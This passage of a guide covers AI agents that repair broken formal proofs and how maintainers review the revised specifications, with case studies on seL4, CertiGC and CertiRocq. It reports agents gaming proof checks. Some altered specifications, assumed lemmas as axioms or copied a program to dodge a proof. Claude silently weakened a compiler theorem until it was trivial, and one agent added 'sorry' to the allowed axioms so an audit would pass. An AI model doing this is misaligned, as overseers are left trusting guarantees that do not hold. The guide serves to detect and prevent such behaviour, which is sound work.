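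## Having AI repair the broken proofs

Once people have decided what the specification should say after a change, the maintainer reruns the proof assistant and gets a list of failed proofs. Working through one of these lists took the seL4 team anywhere from a few days to two person-years. AI can now do much of this work. The developers of F*, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, date the shift to late 2025, when models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 became available inside coding tools (*Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming*).

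### The repair loop

The AI systems that repair proofs are mostly agents, meaning language models that can search files, edit them and run programs without asking a person at each step. An agent repairs a proof in a loop:

1. It runs the proof assistant and reads the errors.
2. It searches the codebase for definitions and lemmas (smaller proved statements that larger proofs build on) that might help with the failed step.
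3. It edits the proof.
4. It runs the proof assistant again, and repeats the loop until no errors remain or it decides that it needs help.

Xu and Odersky (2026), in *Agentic Proof Automation*, describe a typical repair. They were using Lean to prove properties of System Capless, a small formal language that tracks which resources a program may use. When they added memory cells that programs can read and overwrite, proofs broke throughout the project. They asked an agent to fix one file. In 14 minutes, it fixed ten separate problems, mostly by adding cases for the new operations, making 27 edits and running Lean 18 times. It was an ordinary coding agent with one extra tool, which compiles a file and prints each error next to the surrounding lines.

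Agents can also make repairs far from the failed line. In *Are we formal proofs yet?*, Spiwack (2026) describes building a small logic solver in Rocq with AI. When a proof failed because a lemma was missing from another file, the agent often identified the cause and added the lemma there. Traditional automation would have reported the error and left him to find the cause.

Error messages can be too vague to show what is wrong. Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, may report only that a function's guarantee does not hold. *Curriculum Proof Repair with Learned Counterexamples* (Sun, Yang and Pei, 2026) gives the example of a binary search, which looks for a target value in a sorted list by narrowing a range of positions. The proof needs the invariant that every value to the right of position `high` is greater than the target. A faulty version might include `high` itself. If the list is 1, 3,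 5, the target is 5 and `high` is the last position, the faulty version requires 5 to be greater than 5. This counterexample shows the agent that it has to change one ≤ to <.

Sun and colleagues trained a model to write a counterexample before each repair. The model repaired 61.6% of 471 Verus problems on the first attempt, 5.7 percentage points more than Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best system they compared it with.

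Proof repair is older than language models. Pumpkin Patch learned repairs from examples, Pumpkin Pi carried proofs over to equivalent data types, and Sisyphus used test runs to find loop invariants. Xu and Odersky consider these tools excellent for structured, predictable changes but too inflexible for arbitrary ones.

### False steps and changed claims

A proof assistant rejects any step that does not follow, so an agent's wrong guesses waste only time. But it also accepts a valid proof of a changed theorem, and an agent can change what a theorem means by altering only a definition it uses.

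Suppose the bank has a theorem that every operation keeps an account `valid`, and a separate file defines `valid` as "the balance is at least 0". A programmer introduces a bug that lets `withdraw` take the balance below 0, so the proof fails. An agent could make the proof pass by redefining `valid` as "the balance is a whole number". The theorem's text would be unchanged, but it would no longer rule out negative balances.

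An agent could also add a premise, or declare the missing fact an axiom, which the proof assistant accepts without proof. Or it could leave a placeholder for an unfinished proof, such as `sorry` in Lean. Placeholders are easy to catch automatically. For example, *Rubrics, Templates, and Audits* describes an F* setting that makes every such shortcut an error. Changed definitions are harder to catch because many of the changes are legitimate.

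Spiwack saw agents alter his specification and assume lemmas as axioms. One agent copied his entire program to avoid proving a refactored version correct. This was a single small experiment, so it does not show how often agents do such things.

The agent that repaired System Capless handled a similar situation well. One theorem stated that if a step of a program uses only the resources in a set C, the step still works when everything outside C is hidden. The theorem was false under the new rules because they let a program read a memory cell outside C, and hiding that cell would make the step fail. The agent left the affected cases unproved and explained that the rules did not require the cell to be in C. The human agreed and told it to add the requirement. If the agent had instead restricted the theorem to programs that never use memory cells, the proof would have passed and the mistake in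 the rules would have remained.

### How often repairs succeed

Xu and Odersky recorded all their work with agents on the project, which came to more than 14,000 lines of Lean, and divided it into 189 tasks:

| Kind of task | Tasks | Completed | Needed human help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prove a theorem that a human has stated | 51 | 41 (80%) | 20% |
| Repair proofs after a human changes something | 48 | 43 (90%) | 8% |
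| Refactor definitions and proofs | 35 | 28 (80%) | 23% |
| State and prove a property described in words | 23 | 20 (87%) | 35% |
| Answer a question | 21 | 21 (100%) | 0% |
| Routine chores | 11 | 11 (100%) | 9% |
| All | 189 | 164 (87%) | 16% |

The completed tasks include those in which a human helped. Even if every task that needed help was eventually completed, the agents completed about 70% of all tasks, and 81% of the repairs, on their own.

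Repair was the easiest kind of proof work. It took an average of 4.9 runs of Lean, compared with 8.3 for proving a new theorem. Xu and Odersky say this is because a broken proof still shows the intended argument, so it often needs only local fixes. Agents needed more help with refactoring. They needed the most help with turning a description in words into a formal statement, because the human sometimes had to clarify what the statement should be.

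Two of the 48 repairs were not scored as completed, partly completed or failed. These were probably cases where the agent reported a fault in the definitions, which Xu and Odersky scored separately. Such a report can be more useful to a maintainer than a completed repair.

Lean determined whether each proof passed, but Xu and Odersky scored the tasks themselves. They decided where one task ended and the next began, what kind of task each one was, and whether a human had intervened. They published all 58 sessions, so others can check these decisions. They are also experts working on a language they had defined, and a team that inherits an old verified system may give the AI worse guidance.

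The agents had weaknesses that matter for larger changes. They sometimes overlooked an existing lemma because its name or file was unexpected. They also tended to get lost when a proof needed several new lemmas, unless a human broke the work into stages. The most laborious changes to seL4, such as adding reply capabilities, needed such proofs.

Reports from other projects describe a similar division of work. Ilya Sergey used Lean to verify the borrow checker of Move, a language for blockchain programs. The borrow checker controls how programs share references to data. According to an overview from the developers of Lean (2026), Claude repaired proofs and handled routine cases, but people still had to devise new proof strategies. The project produced 39,000 lines in 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. The estimate is uncertain because nobody did the same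 work by hand.

An existing proof can help even when the new theorem is about different code. CertiRocq, a verified compiler, can translate programs into either of two closely related intermediate forms. Human experts had spent several months proving one translation correct. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* describes how Paraskevopoulou had Claude adapt that proof to the other translation. She guided the work but wrote none of the new proof code. She thinks AI can complete more of a proof when it has a closely related one to work from. A maintainer usually has one, because the old version of the proof is in the project's history.

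### Results on seL4 theorems

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, trained a model, AutoReal-Prover, on seL4 proofs and tested it on 660 other seL4 theorems. It proved 341 of them (51.67%). He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, used AI to prove up to 77.6% of the theorems in a test set from FVEL, a benchmark built from seL4's proofs.

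These percentages do not show which system is better, because the tests differed in several ways:

| | Zhang and colleagues | He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Theorems | Every theorem in ten files, one from each category of seL4 proof | Mostly a random selection from across seL4, plus theorems from three separate parts of the project |
| Help with each theorem | The definitions and lemmas that the human proof used | The current state of the proof, and automatic searches of Isabelle's library |
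| Method | Up to 256 complete proofs, written without feedback from Isabelle | A step-by-step search in which Isabelle tried each proposed step |

Zhang and colleagues' system depended heavily on the definitions and lemmas from the human proof. On 105 of the theorems, it proved 54.29% with them and 22.86% without them. With only 5 attempts per theorem, the overall success rate fell to 37.12%. Excluding four categories with fewer than ten theorems each, success rates ranged from 28% for the file about the C code to 72% for one about capDL.

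The system built by He and colleagues used its model to generate 128 possible next steps at a time. It discarded any step that led to a claim with a counterexample and continued from the most promising results. If the search stalled, it ran Sledgehammer, an Isabelle tool that passes a goal to several automatic provers. Sledgehammer alone proved 40.3% of the theorems.

He and colleagues chose most of their benchmark's test theorems at random, so the model had probably trained on proofs of closely related ones. It proved 69.8% of the theorems in the three separate parts of seL4, which were not in its training data. It proved only about 20% of the 393 theorems whose human proofs exceed ten lines. In the failed searches that the researchers examined, about 61% of the errors came from steps that named a lemma, method or constant that did not exist in that context.

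Neither test measured proof repair. The theorems already had finished proofs in seL4, so nearly all of them were true, and seL4 already contained the lemmas needed to prove them. The systems also worked on one theorem at a time while the rest of seL4 stayed fixed. After a real change, a theorem may be false, a necessary lemma may not exist, and rewording one invariant can break hundreds of other proofs. But repair is easier in one respect, because the agent can start from the old proof, which these tests withheld. The results could overestimate or underestimate how well the same systems would repair proofs.

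seL4's history would allow a more direct test. Researchers could restore the proofs to the point just before the team added SGISignalCap, apply the new code and specification, and have agents repair everything that fails. They could then compare the result with the repairs the seL4 developers made.

Both groups used small models, with at most about 7 billion parameters, partly to keep costs down. He et al. left open whether agents built on the strongest models could replace parts of their system. We therefore can't tell from either group's results how well the best agents of late 2026 would do on seL4.

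### Evidence from maintenance work

*Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (Ochem, 2026) describes a real case of maintenance. Ochem is chief product officer at AdaCore, which sells SPARK tools, so he has an interest in the result. Seven years earlier, he had proved that some memory-copying code was correct. The code had not changed, but its proof no longer passed with the latest prover. He expected the repair to take several days by hand and had put it off for years.

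He gave an agent the code, the tools and his blog post about the original proof. After some discussion of strategy, the agent fixed the proof in about an hour. He then asked it to make the proof easier to check, and it reduced the time limit for each check from 600 seconds to 120. The agent spent most of its time running the prover.

This was a favourable case because Ochem had written the specification years before, the code already met it, and the comments and assertions in the code explained much of the reasoning. It belongs to the class of changes where only the proof needs work. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a similar loop for new software, in which agents wrote and verified security code in SPARK, including an implementation of TLS 1.3, the protocol that protects most web traffic.

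Porting a proof to a new framework is a larger job, since both the notation and the available lemmas can change. *Proofs Promptly* (Ioannidis, Swamy and colleagues, 2026) describes agents doing this and other proof work. The human expert described each problem in words, reviewed the specifications that the agents wrote, and occasionally supplied an important invariant. The researchers call their account anecdotal and give no success rate, but they conclude that the approach is now useful in practice. Spiwack mentions one such port, in which Swamy moved a verified garbage collector from one version of F* to another. Spiwack thinks it still took a lot of human work, though considerably less than porting it by hand.

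In another F* project, experts wrote the specification as precise formal interfaces. Agents then used existing proofs as templates to produce a contribution of 253 commits that changed hundreds of files. The specification did not cover speed, so people still had to measure how fast the resulting C code ran.

### When the specification has to change too

A bug report or feature request usually comes without a formal specification. *SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) studied how much this matters, using 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. In one issue, a plotting library cut off part of a histogram. The formal specification for the fix requires the library to calculate the smallest box that contains every point of the plot.

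The researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 fix the issues under several conditions and ran each project's hidden tests on the results:

| What the model had | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| The issue and the code | 85.0% |
| Also a verifier, and an instruction to write its own specification | 83.8–85.6% |
| Also the names of the functions and files to change, but no specification | 88.2% |
| A correct specification and a verifier | 94.0–96.2% |

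The ranges cover three verification tools. Writing its own specification gave the model no clear benefit, but a correct specification helped a lot. Part of that gain came from the specification naming the functions involved, which showed the model where to make changes. But the gain was still about 7 percentage points larger than from showing the model those locations alone.

In a separate test of specification writing, only 56% of the model's specifications passed an audit. The most common fault was correctly describing some of the required behaviour but omitting the rest. In the bank's case, an agent might specify that `withdraw` stays within a new overdraft limit but omit the same requirement for scheduled payments. The proof about `withdraw` would pass, but scheduled payments could still exceed the limit.

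AI also wrote the correct specifications, but under conditions that a maintainer rarely has. The models could see the hidden tests and the known fix, whereas someone specifying a new feature has no known fix to work from. The researchers then checked that the fixed code met each specification, that the original faulty code did not, and that the specification rejected most versions with small deliberate errors. Other models searched for further faults.

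The guarantee is also limited because the proofs cover a version of each fix written for the verification tool, and AI judges decided whether the Python code did the same thing. AI also audited the specifications, so the 56% figure is less certain than a proof result. Even so, the experiment suggests that AI is much better at meeting a correct specification than at working out a complete one from an issue.

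### Instructions for a repair agent

A maintainer can prevent many bad repairs by deciding in advance what the agent may change. Suppose the bank has given each account its own overdraft limit and approved the new specification of `withdraw`. The instructions to the agent might be:

- **Task:** Restore the proofs that failed after this change. Do not change the program.
- **Files you may edit:** The proof files, and one new file for extra lemmas.
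- **Frozen files:** The specification, the theorem statements, the environment assumptions, and every definition that any of these use, directly or indirectly.
- **Forbidden shortcuts:** Do not add axioms, placeholders or premises to existing theorems, and do not make a second copy of a function to avoid a proof.
- **Background:** Read the description of the change, the last passing version of each proof, and the attached list of useful lemmas.
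- **Checking:** Check single files as you work, then rebuild the whole project from the beginning.
- **Stop and report:** Stop if a frozen statement looks false, if a repair would require changing a frozen file, or if you have run the checker 30 times on one proof without success.

The frozen definitions have to include indirect ones because, as with `valid`, a theorem's meaning can change while its wording stays the same. The agent can safely invent new lemmas, since the proof assistant checks them and they only serve to prove the frozen theorems. The same applies to loop invariants that exist only to help a proof. But an invariant the bank wants for its own sake, such as the limit on how far an account can be overdrawn, should be frozen.

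Xu and Odersky, as well as He and colleagues, found that models overlook lemmas or invent ones that do not exist. The list of useful lemmas addresses this weakness. The limit of 30 runs is only a starting point, but it leaves room for repairs like the one to System Capless, which took 18.

Agents do not always follow instructions. Xu and Odersky found that theirs kept misusing one Lean command despite repeated corrections and a standing instruction about it. The maintainer should therefore enforce the important rules with software, for example by making the frozen files read-only. Sun and colleagues used a program that compared the code before and after each repair. If the agent had changed the executable code or the user's specification, the repair counted as a failure, even if Verus accepted it.

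Spiwack recommends keeping the important statements in separate files from the long proofs, because reviewers tend to miss a changed statement among hundreds of changed proof lines. He admits he did not do this in his own project, where one proof file grew to more than 7,000 lines and he lost track of what was in it.

The rule about false statements matters most. Before trying to repair a proof, the agent should look for a counterexample. In Isabelle, it can use QuickCheck, which tries random values, and Nitpick, which searches small models. False statements can also arise by accident. When He and colleagues examined 241 theorems that their system had failed to prove, they found counterexamples in the searches for 23 of them. They think the usual cause was an assumption lost when the benchmark's creators extracted the theorem from seL4.

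For example, the bank may have an older theorem that the total of all balances is never negative. With overdrafts this is false. If the bank has a single account with a balance of 100 and a limit of 50, a withdrawal of 120 leaves a total of −20. The agent should leave the theorem failing and report:

- which theorem is false, and the counterexample
- the change that made it false
- the smallest revision that would make it true, in this case that the total is never less than minus the sum of all overdraft limits
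- which other proofs use the theorem.

The people responsible for the requirements then decide whether the weaker statement is enough. If they approve it, the maintainer edits the frozen file and restarts the agent. If it isn't enough, for instance because a regulator requires the bank to keep the total positive, the bank has to change the overdraft feature instead.

If the agent reaches its limit without finding a counterexample, the theorem may still be true. The report should then describe the step that failed and what the agent tried, so that a proof engineer can suggest a missing lemma or a different strategy.

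Strict rules will sometimes delay legitimate changes. Under these instructions, an agent could have proposed leaving SGISignalCap out of the initialiser's theorem, as Klein did, but would have had to wait for somebody like him to approve it.

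## Reviewing the revised specification after the proofs pass

When a repair agent has finished and the whole project builds without errors, the maintainer knows that the theorem holds but not yet whether it is the theorem the project needs. In one well-documented repair, a proof engineer found an out-of-date assumption in the specification two days after the proof assistant accepted the main theorem.

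*AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (Wang, 2026) describes using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to finish a long-running revision of CertiGC's proof. CertiGC is a garbage collector written in C and verified in Rocq.

### How the old invariant became false

A garbage collector frees memory that a program no longer uses. It starts from the roots, which are the pointers the running program holds directly, follows pointers from object to object, and treats anything it cannot reach as garbage.

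Most objects are useful only briefly, so CertiGC divides them by age into generations, with the youngest in generation 0. To collect a young generation, it copies the objects still in use to an older generation, redirects pointers to the copies and reuses the space. It saves time by not searching the older generations, but this is safe only if no object in them holds the only pointer to a young object.

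CertiGC's original proof ruled this out by relying on the invariant that no older object points to a younger one. The invariant held because a new object could point only to objects that already existed, and programs could not change an object after creating it.

Many programming languages let programs change existing objects. Suppose a program sets field k of an object x in generation 2 to point to an object y in generation 0. If x holds the only pointer to y, a collector that skips generation 2 will miss y and reuse its memory while x still points there.

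The revised collector prevents this with a write barrier, a piece of code that runs when a program updates a pointer. It records the location (x, k) in a list called the remembered set of generation 0. When the collector next collects generation 0, it treats (x, k) as an extra root and finds y. The new invariant is:

If a pointer leads from an older generation to a younger generation g, the remembered set of g contains the pointer's location.

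This invariant is weaker than the old one, since a heap with no such pointers satisfies it trivially. Because the invariant is a premise of CertiGC's main theorem, weakening it strengthens the theorem, which now covers more heaps, including those in which programs have changed old objects. The theorem's conclusion is still that the objects reachable from the roots form the same graph after a collection as before, although their addresses may change.

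### What Codex did and what Wang decided

People had worked on the revision since November 2024. Before Codex started work, they had written the remembered sets, verified the function that processes the sets' entries and worked on a specification for the write barrier.

Codex proposed the new invariant and wrote its first formal definition. Wang then judged that it was the right replacement, which required understanding the collector, the write barrier and the guarantee users needed. Codex did much of the proof that each step of a collection preserves the invariant. For example, the collector clears a generation's remembered set after collecting that generation, so the proof has to show that no remaining pointer needed the deleted entries.

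Codex could add or change lemmas freely, but it had to discuss any new or changed definition. It could add a precondition to a C function's specification only with evidence that the program needed it. Codex proposed several preconditions while working on the function that scans copied objects. Wang rejected those that the existing specifications did not justify, and removed an existing condition that was too strong.

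Between 22 April and 3 May 2026, Wang sent Codex 415 prompts. Codex made 13,305 tool calls, such as searches, edits and runs of Rocq, over 59.3 active hours.

| Dates | Main work | Prompts | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22–27 April | Proofs that the C code carries out an abstract description of collection | 126 | 4,840 |
| 28–29 April | Main theorem about the abstract description | 155 | 5,775 |
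| 30 April | Further work after Rocq had accepted the theorem | 53 | 759 |
| 1–3 May | Premise audit, cleanup and merging | 81 | 1,931 |

### The old assumption behind a passing theorem

Rocq accepted the main theorem on 29 April. On 1 May, Wang did a premise audit, which checks whether the conditions in which the code is actually used justify each assumption of the final theorem.

The audit was necessary because CertiGC's proof has two parts. One shows that the C code carries out the abstract description of a collection if a precondition holds when the program calls the collector. The other is the main theorem, which has its own premises. Wang checked whether the C code's precondition justified the theorem's premises and found the old invariant still in the precondition. From there, the old invariant had passed into the invariant of the collector's main loop and then into the precondition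 for collecting each generation.

The guarantee for the C code therefore covered only heaps with no pointers from older to younger objects. It excluded the heap with x and y, the kind the revision was meant to support. Rocq reported no error because the old invariant implies the new one, so a proof that assumes the old invariant can always supply the premise that the main theorem needs. Wang removed the old condition and put the new invariant into the specification of the C code.

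The mistaken condition came from the earlier human proof, not from the AI, and had been true until programs could change objects. If a maintainer had frozen the specification during the repair to stop an agent from weakening it, the outdated condition would have remained.

CertiGC is a single case with no comparison group. Wang was an expert who had helped build the underlying proof library, and others cannot check the transcripts, which are private. About a fifth of all the prompts came in the last three days, but those prompts also covered cleanup and merging, so they do not measure the effort of the audit alone.

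### Silent weakening

An AI system can also introduce such a fault itself through silent weakening, an unnoticed change to a definition, premise or theorem that makes the proof easier by guaranteeing less. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, Paraskevopoulou reports a clear example that she observed when Claude was adapting a proof for the CertiRocq compiler.

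Part of the planned theorem concerned programs that run forever. The formal model gives each run an amount of fuel, which falls with every step. The plan was to show that if the source program runs out of fuel when started with f, the compiled program also runs out when started with some f′ ≥ f. Because f can be as large as we like, this would show that a program that runs forever still does so after compilation.

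The plan failed because compilation can remove steps. For instance, applying one variable to another takes three steps in the source program and two in the compiled one. Claude removed the condition f′ ≥ f from the statement and set f′ to 0. This reduced the statement to the claim that a compiled program runs out of fuel if it starts with none, which is trivially true and proves nothing about programs that run forever.

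The change was found during the proof of the top-level theorem. If no later theorem had needed the missing condition, only a person reading the statement would have been likely to notice. In a later post, *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), Paraskevopoulou writes that she has since used language models to prove that compilation preserves non-terminating behaviour.

### Six checks

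In CertiGC the fault was in a condition nobody had edited, and in CertiRocq it was in a statement the AI had changed. A review therefore has to cover both the edits and the unchanged assumptions.

| Check | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Separate specification edits from proof edits | A changed definition among thousands of changed proof lines | An old assumption that nobody edited |
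| Read the changed definitions, premises and theorem statements | A missing condition, or a premise that assumes the conclusion | Errors that look right, such as quantifiers in the wrong order |
| Trace each premise to its justification | A stale premise, or one that callers cannot meet | Assumptions built into the model without being premises |
| List axioms and unfinished proofs | A fact that the proof uses but nobody has proved | Extra premises and weaker definitions |
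| Find inputs on which the old and new specifications differ | Consequences that are hard to see in the text | Errors that both versions share |
| Ask the owner of the requirement about those inputs | A correct formal statement of the wrong rule | Cases that nobody shows the owner |

### Separating and reading the edits

Software can do much of the work of separating proof edits from other edits. *ProsaBuddy* (2026) describes agents that prove lemmas about whether real-time programs meet their deadlines. The system saves a copy of the file before an agent starts. Afterwards it compares the structure of the two versions and rejects the result if anything outside the proof has changed, apart from imports of two trusted libraries. Inside the proof, the agent may use only proof steps and queries, so it cannot add an axiom or a new notation that changes how Rocq interprets a formula.

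The audit runs in a separate process, so the agent cannot interfere with it through its own Rocq session. But nobody has verified the audit program, and it relies on the Rocq compiler and a tool that extracts the file's structure.

This strict rule suits repairs that leave the theorem unchanged. When the specification itself changes, the comparison gives the reviewer a list of what to read. The list should include every changed definition that the theorem uses, directly or indirectly, even if the definition is in a proof directory, as seL4's translation into capDL is.

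Invariants need particular care. *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor against an In-Order Weak-Memory ISA* (2026) let AI agents change invariants and helper lemmas freely but required human approval for changes to the agreed hardware design or specifications. This freedom is safe if an invariant serves only to prove the final theorem. But CertiGC's new invariant became a premise of the main theorem and part of the precondition for the C code, so a person had to approve it.

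Reading a formal statement is an unreliable way to judge it. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people whether formal rules would keep a player safe and let it complete its task in a simple game of capture the flag. Participants were right only 45% of the time on average. They tended to call specifications valid, so they judged valid ones more accurately than faulty ones. Some had no background in formal methods, and the rules were written in temporal logic, so the figure may not apply to experts reading Isabelle or Rocq. But a reviewer who sees a passing proof has an extra reason to expect the specification to be right.

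Dalal's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes how Succinct, a company that builds cryptographic proof systems, used Claude to formalise about 30 pages of cryptographic arguments in Lean. Claude had instructions never to update a definition or theorem statement unless a person explicitly asked for it. It wrote the proofs largely on its own, and most of the human effort went into the definitions and theorem statements, which took dozens of rounds of review.

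Some of the errors in them were hard to spot. Claude repeatedly put quantifiers in the wrong order. In the bank example, it might turn "for every account, there is a customer who owns it" into "there is a customer who owns every account". The wording is almost the same, but the second version means that a single customer owns all the accounts. Claude also defined attackers who knew less at each round of the protocol than a real attacker would.

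The team then had Claude build a document showing each Lean statement next to its English version. Dalal reports that the team found most of these problems only once it had this document, and he recommends building one early. He also recommends writing the definitions and theorem statements by hand and using the model only for proofs. The whole formalisation took one to two times as long as writing the paper, compared with the ten times he says is common.

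Dalal never saw Claude add axioms or weaken a statement to make a proof easier. When a faulty definition had weakened a theorem, Claude proved the stronger version claimed in the paper. Dalal's account is a developer's description of one project, and Paraskevopoulou saw the opposite behaviour from a similar model. Neither account shows how often models weaken statements without saying so.

A second AI system can help decide what a person should read first. *M2F* (2026) describes a system that formalises mathematics textbooks and uses AI reviewers in this way, but leaves the final judgment of each statement to a human expert. The paper notes that a reviewing model may make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the statement.

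Proving does not replace human review either. *AuXSpec* (2026) compares the two as ways of finding errors in formal specifications of programming problems. Of 14 problems with specification errors, only 3 had errors that both methods detected.

### Tracing premises

In a premise audit, the reviewer has to check both that the code's precondition implies every premise of the theorem and that real callers can meet that precondition. CertiGC's stale condition was strong enough to pass the first check, but it failed the second because a program that changes old objects cannot guarantee that no older object points to a younger one.

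A proof assistant can check the first direction, and it can check the second for verified callers. Checking the second for other callers requires someone who knows how people use the code.

The replacement premise needs tracing too. It is true only if every update that creates a pointer from an older object to a younger one goes through the write barrier. If a compiler left out the barrier for one kind of update, the remembered set would lack an entry and the collector could free an object still in use, even though the proof of the collector would still pass. Unless the team also verifies the code that performs the updates, this condition belongs in the register of assumptions, with the compiler's maintainer as its owner.

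A set of premises can also be impossible to satisfy. The bank could prove any guarantee from the premises "the balance is above 100" and "the account is empty", because anything follows from a contradiction. The proof would be valid but would never apply to a real withdrawal. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) mentions a formalisation in physics where human review caught a statement that held only trivially.

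The reviewer can guard against this by constructing a concrete state that meets all the premises. It should be one the revision was supposed to allow, because an ordinary state may meet the premises even when they are wrong. In CertiGC, an empty heap would have satisfied the stale precondition, but the heap with x and y would have violated it even with (x, k) in the remembered set, exposing the mistake.

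### Listing axioms and unfinished proofs

Lean has a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on, and Rocq has a similar one. Because these commands follow dependencies from lemma to lemma, they can find an unfinished proof in another file, which a search for `sorry` in the theorem's own file would miss. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) used Lean's command to audit every compiled proof from three AI models. These commands don't check whether a theorem's statement is the right one.

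An unproved fact disappears from the list of axioms if somebody turns it into a premise. Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE*, describe how this can make a formalisation look more complete than it is. They used AI agents to write 126,367 lines of Lean for a theorem in quantum computing. On 29 April 2026, 114 of the 283 target statements were not yet fully formalised, although only the main theorem still contained an explicit placeholder. One early theorem had included its own conclusion in a bundle of assumptions that it took as a premise.

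To find such cases, Lu and colleagues wrote a program that compares the terms in each premise with those in the conclusion. A second program searches for names such as "Bridge", "Package" and "Assumptions", which the agents often gave to unproved material. When the researchers later ran the second program on old versions of the project, it flagged 63 statements in the 6 May version and none in versions from 11 May onwards. Both programs check wording, so they can miss an assumption under an unfamiliar name. An expert who had co-written the original paper also audited the main theorem statements, and the team read the definitions behind them.

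When a theorem in this project temporarily depended on an unfinished proof, the axiom check failed. One agent then added `sorry` to the list of allowed axioms, and the check passed. An audit detected the change 14 minutes later, and it never reached the main version of the project. The researchers recorded only one such case, but it shows why a maintainer should keep the checks, as well as the specification, in files that the agent cannot edit.

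### Finding inputs on which the versions differ

A simple edit to a specification can have much more complex effects. In the overdraft revision, the condition b ≥ a becomes b + 50 ≥ a. A reviewer can easily see this edit without thinking through what it allows. *A Manifesto for Semantic Model Differencing* (2014) makes this argument about software models in general, and proposes comparing the meanings of two versions instead of their texts.

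*An Interim Summary on Semantic Model Differencing* (2014) gives a definition. If sem(e) is the set of everything that a version e allows, then:

diff(e₁, e₂) = everything in sem(e₁) that is not in sem(e₂).

Each member of this set is a "diff witness", a concrete case that one version allows and the other forbids. For `withdraw`, a case consists of the balance before the call, the amount and the balance afterwards. Withdrawing 120 from a balance of 100 gives two witnesses, because only the new specification allows a final balance of −20 and only the old one allows 100.

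Comparing the old and new specifications in both directions can reveal weakening. Suppose an agent cannot prove the old guarantee and adds the precondition a ≤ b. The new specification no longer covers a withdrawal of 120 from a balance of 100, so it allows any final balance, even −500. In the other direction there is no witness, because the new version allows everything the old one did. This result means that the specification has only become looser. The bank may want that, but somebody should confirm it.

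For CertiGC, the heap with x, y and the location (x, k) recorded in the remembered set is a witness, since the new invariant allows it and the old one does not. If the set lacks (x, k), both invariants forbid the heap.

To search for a witness, the maintainer can state in Isabelle that the two versions are equivalent and have Nitpick or QuickCheck look for a counterexample. AI agents can help too. During the work on the out-of-order processor, agents found that its specification was imprecise, gave examples of behaviour that the simpler reference design did not allow, and proposed the correct fix.

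A search may return many similar witnesses, so the maintainer has to choose informative ones. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) uses four kinds of test, which check that a precondition accepts valid inputs and rejects invalid ones, and that a guarantee accepts correct results and rejects wrong ones. In one of its examples, a faulty specification for searching a sorted list requires every value to be larger than the one before, so it wrongly rejects a valid list that contains the same number twice. Tests that use only lists without repeated values would miss this error.

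Sometimes the maintainer has several candidate revisions to choose from, perhaps because an AI system has proposed them. Cunha and Macedo (2025), in *Synthesizing Test Cases for Narrowing Specification Candidates*, generate a set of cases that distinguishes all the candidates from one another. In their example, a building's rules are supposed to let only researchers into a secure laboratory. The rules require every employee to have a key that doesn't open the laboratory, but they don't prevent an employee from also having one that does.

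Four repairs would each keep employees out of the laboratory, and the owner's judgments on two cases are enough to choose between them. If the owner accepts both cases, the right repair allows employees to have no keys. If the owner accepts the second but rejects the first because every employee should have a key, a different repair is right.

For N candidates that all differ in meaning, the smallest set of cases that distinguishes them all has between log₂ N and N − 1 cases. Cunha and Macedo generate all the cases at once, so an expert who doesn't read formal logic can answer them in one sitting. The answers may also show that none of the candidates is right.

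Comparing two versions of a specification cannot reveal an error that both contain. For example, neither `withdraw` specification distinguishes a resent request from a new one.

### Asking the owner of the requirement

A witness shows that two specifications differ, but the tool that finds it cannot determine which one is right. *Summarizing Semantic Model Differences* (2014) describes a model of a company that was revised to correct three mistakes an expert had found. Employees should be able to have more than two tasks, managers should count as employees, and every employee should have exactly one manager. One of the witnesses was a manager who manages herself, which only the revised model allows.

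Each correction was reasonable on its own, but the last two together allow this case. A proof can't establish whether the company wants to allow it.

For the overdraft, the maintainer might show the bank these cases:

| Balance before | Withdrawal | Old specification | New specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 120 | Refuse, leave 100 | Pay, leave −20 |
| 100 | 150 | Refuse, leave 100 | Pay, leave −50 |
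| 100 | 151 | Refuse, leave 100 | Refuse, leave 100 |
| −20 | 30 | Cannot arise | Pay, leave −50 |

In the last row, the formula allows a customer who is already overdrawn to withdraw again. The bank asked for customers to be able to overdraw by up to 50, and may not have considered this case.

People tend to approve what they see, so the maintainer should first hide the last column and ask the owner what ought to happen in each case. Wang knew the CertiGC collector well enough to judge such cases without help, but a bank's proof engineer usually has to ask whoever is responsible for overdrafts.

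If the bank decides that overdrawn customers must pay money in before they withdraw again, the condition for paying out becomes b ≥ 0 and b + 50 ≥ a. The maintainer then has to revise the specification and the code again, and the agent has to repair another set of broken proofs.

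## Keeping specification and code in step over time

Large revisions like CertiGC's are rare, and somebody reviews them. Between revisions, developers fix bugs, tidy the code and add small features, sometimes many times a day. Any of these edits can make the code differ from its specification. Teams use three methods to find such differences:

| Method | What it detects | Cost per change | What it misses |
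|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun the proofs | Any behaviour of the verified code that the specification forbids | Minutes to hours of computing, and sometimes a proof repair | Code outside the proof, and errors in the specification |
| Test the code against an executable model | Inputs on which the code and the model disagree | Hours of computing a day, and an edit to the model when behaviour changes | Inputs that no test tries, and errors that code and model share |
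| Check recorded runs against the specification | Steps in a real run that the specification forbids | Little once the recording works, but building it can take months | Anything that did not happen in a recorded run |

Only the proofs cover every input, but the other two methods also work on unverified code, such as the connecting layers where Fonseca and colleagues found most of their bugs.

### Proofs on every change

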